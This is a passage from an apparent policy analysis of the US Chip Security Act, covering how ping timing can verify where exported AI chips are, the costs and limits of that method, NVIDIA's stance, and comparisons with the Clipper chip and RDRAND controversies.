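If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic mechanisms would be due by December 2027, and the stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman, who has no legal background, suspects that the chip industry pressed for the longer deadlines. Rehman also objects to the bill's call for "periodic" inspections, because only random or short-notice visits would stop an owner from moving chips before inspectors arrived.

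The Chip Security Act's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other export-control measures to that bill. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) covers China's response. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) explains that his was the last approval needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. The Act was therefore very likely to be in the defence bill, but the final text was still not public on 4 December, so nobody outside the negotiations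 knew which version it would contain.

### How a reply time limits distance

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. If a server sends a ping and receives the chip's reply after a time t, the signal has made the trip twice, so the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

d ≤ 300,000 × t / 2,

with d in kilometres and t in seconds. A reply after 4 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 600 kilometres away.

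Suppose a buyer has promised to keep a chip in Kuala Lumpur, and a trusted "landmark" server there pings it. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,500 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds however good the equipment, and a faster reply rules Shenzhen out. With several landmark servers, each reply time gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Satellite positioning would not work as well, because the signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake.

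In practice the circles are larger than they need to be, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, cables take detours, and equipment along the way adds delays. Every extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the radius, so to place a chip within 20 miles (32 kilometres), the system must account for all but about 0.2 milliseconds of delay.

An owner who wants to cheat can delay a chip's reply to a ping but cannot make it arrive early. A late reply enlarges the circle in which the chip could be, and a chip that might be anywhere on Earth attracts attention. AI Frontiers and the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* both make this argument in favour of pings. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, warns that owners could fool the system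 with artificial delays or by routing traffic through other computers. Both tactics add time, so the argument largely answers this objection.

However, the timing locates only the device that signs the reply. With a copy of the chip's secret key, a machine in the approved country could answer for a chip somewhere else. James Petrie, one of the designers of flexHEG, told AI Frontiers that NVIDIA keeps the key on the chip, where it is very small and difficult to remove. Location checks, like other attestation, therefore depend on there being no copy of the key.

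A missing response is also hard to interpret. The chip may be in a data centre that has no outside connection for security reasons, or it may be in storage, since large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once.

### CSET's assessment

The most detailed evaluation is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It compares the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It concludes that the best approach is a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Pings cost less than inspections and scale better as the number of chips grows.

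CSET gives location verification qualified support. It expects the technique to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but it also finds significant shortcomings that limit the net value and that it thinks have received too little attention. CSET estimates that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to tell two nearby data centres apart. A ping also cannot show who is using the chip. CSIS gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

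CSET would let companies choose their own methods at first. After a trial period, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, would decide whether to impose one. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. This would address an American regulator's doubts about a vendor that profits from every sale, but it would do little for a foreign buyer who distrusts the American government.

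Estimates of the cost of location verification vary, but all are small beside the value of the chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSIS gives a similar figure for the firmware alone and adds $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers. The top of that range would buy about 400 H100s at $30,000 each. Neither estimate includes staff to investigate the leads the system produces, and AI Frontiers describes BIS as badly underfunded.

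Location checks could help a verifier of training compute count chips. Rehman points out that the bill lets the Commerce Department record where each exported chip is and who uses it, and argues that this record should be compulsory because a future treaty could use it. The record could add to the incomplete information about who owns the world's AI chips, but it would not show what operations the chips perform.

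### What NVIDIA said in public and in private

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also wanted the technology validated at global scale before it became mandatory. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, calls this a Catch-22, because the associations oppose deployment and then cite the lack of it.

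Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who co-sponsored the House bill, gave a different account of NVIDIA's view in November 2026. He told MIT Technology Review that when the measures came up in technical discussions, the company's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", but that they had never put it in writing. Newsroom America notes that NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account, so the only source for it is Foster, who wants the bill to pass.

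By May 2025, NVIDIA had acknowledged that it would be technically feasible to develop a system for sending limited data, including location. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their GPUs across several sites. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses data from the servers and communication delays to assess where chips are. On 30 November 2026, about two weeks after Foster's interview, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for "neocloud" providers, companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, outside the United States.

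NVIDIA, the largest vendor, is about to require of its own customers what the association called infeasible, which makes the association's claim hard to defend. The association could still have been right about the industry as a whole, since Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs, about half a percent of the world's 20 million or so advanced AI chips. NVIDIA has not said when the requirement begins, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. Voltgrid News also reports that the attestation the tool relies on works only with Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, which leaves out the H20.

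The requirement also complicates NVIDIA's earlier argument that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". Fleet Intelligence is not a backdoor in the usual sense, because NVIDIA has announced it and nothing public suggests that it can control a chip, so the tool is consistent with NVIDIA's denial over the H20. But a customer who must run the software as a condition of buying the chips has much less control over it than one who chose to install it.

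### The Clipper chip comparison

Critics compare the Act to the Clipper chip of the 1990s, and CSIS calls the parallels striking. In its account, European and Asian companies responded to Clipper by promoting the privacy of their own products, while American companies lost business and reputation. CSIS fears that compulsory tracking would make foreign customers suspicious of American chips in general and give competitors the same advantage, "the ability to sell trust". It sees the H20 dispute as an early example.

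The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that Clipper would have let the government read private messages, whereas a ping shows roughly where a chip is and nothing about the work it does. It also says that a ping needs only a software update, while Clipper needed new hardware, and that companies would run the system themselves and notify the government only of suspected diversion or tampering. The Action Fund adds that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", which does not necessarily ban such mechanisms.

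The events of 2013 fit the supporters' case better. Intel had described RDRAND openly, and open source projects other than Linux limited its use only after newspapers revealed the NSA's Bullrun program. Suspicion then spread to chips that no document named, because outsiders could not tell which ones the agency had influenced. By contrast, buyers know which chips have a declared location feature and what it is for, so they can object to it or study the messages it sends.

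The government was open about Clipper but still gave it up after a public fight. The two cases suggest that people reject a declared feature because of what it lets someone do, and distrust a chip because of what someone may have hidden in it. A ping gives its operator far less power than Clipper would have. But declaring the ping offers limited reassurance about hidden features, since the leaked NSA budget had provided for both covert influence on companies' products and open use of them. A buyer who remembers that will ask whether the chip has other features that weren't declared.

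The feature could also make a hidden one slightly harder to notice, though this is an inference. If a data centre's GPUs have no reason to contact outside servers, any contact is suspicious, but once regular pings are normal, the operator has to examine what each message contains. Short messages in a published format, sent only to known servers, would keep that manageable. The Action Fund claims that the software could not read a customer's data. That depends on how the software is written, and customers could check it only if NVIDIA published the code.

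The H20 dispute supports the critics on one point, because the Chinese regulator used a proposal for tracking as evidence against a chip that, as far as anyone has shown, had no tracking in it. The dispute is weaker evidence of lost trust, because the regulator had commercial and political reasons to discourage purchases whatever it believed about the chip.

Foster, a supporter himself, has also made the supporters' case harder to argue. He told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, which would require advanced GPUs to have a licence that is verified before the chip can connect. Whoever issued the licences could stop a chip from working by withholding one. That would be close to the kill switch the Action Fund says nobody wants, and it gives foreign buyers deciding whether to accept pings reason to consider that licensing may follow.

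### Declining the chip

A buyer who cannot resolve these doubts can refuse the chip. Ts'o advised this for processors, and China's security ministry did the same in July 2025, when it suggested that organisations with secrets use domestic chips and operating systems for key confidential posts.

China has shown that it can enforce such a choice. In March 2023 its internet regulator opened a security review of Micron, the American memory chip maker, and less than two months later announced that the company had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of them. The laws behind the H20 summons allowed fines of at most 500,000 yuan, roughly $70,000, so a review like Micron's was a much greater threat to NVIDIA.

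Rejecting a distrusted AI chip is far more disruptive than rejecting a hardware random number generator was. A Linux user who distrusted RDRAND kept the processor and at worst waited longer for the computer to start. A company that rejects an AI accelerator loses all of the chip's computing power and has to find a replacement. In July 2025 a group of Democratic senators wrote that chips like the H20 gave China capabilities that its domestic chips could not provide. The senators were arguing against the sales and had reason to stress the gap, but NVIDIA expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s, which also suggests that Chinese customers saw a difference.

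NVIDIA is also losing sales in China. It made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in its most recent quarter, according to Faisal, but has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. It has stopped selling the H200, a more powerful chip that Washington still allows into China case by case. Suspicion of backdoors is only one cause of the decline. Another measure bound for the defence bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

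Both sides of the American debate expect other countries to buy elsewhere if Washington gets the policy wrong. CSIS thinks tracking would push them towards suppliers that seem more neutral, and notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter jet partly because they worry about American control through its software. The Action Fund thinks the alternative to tracking is a broad ban on exports to places where smuggling is a risk, which would be more likely to drive those customers away.

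Buyers of a domestic chip still have to trust its vendor and the government with power over that vendor. The chip may also come from a foreign factory. CSIS cites allegations that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, obtained more than two million chips from Taiwan's TSMC through front companies. If the allegations are true, a Chinese customer who chose Huawei to avoid foreign backdoors could still have received a chip that a foreign factory had the chance to alter.
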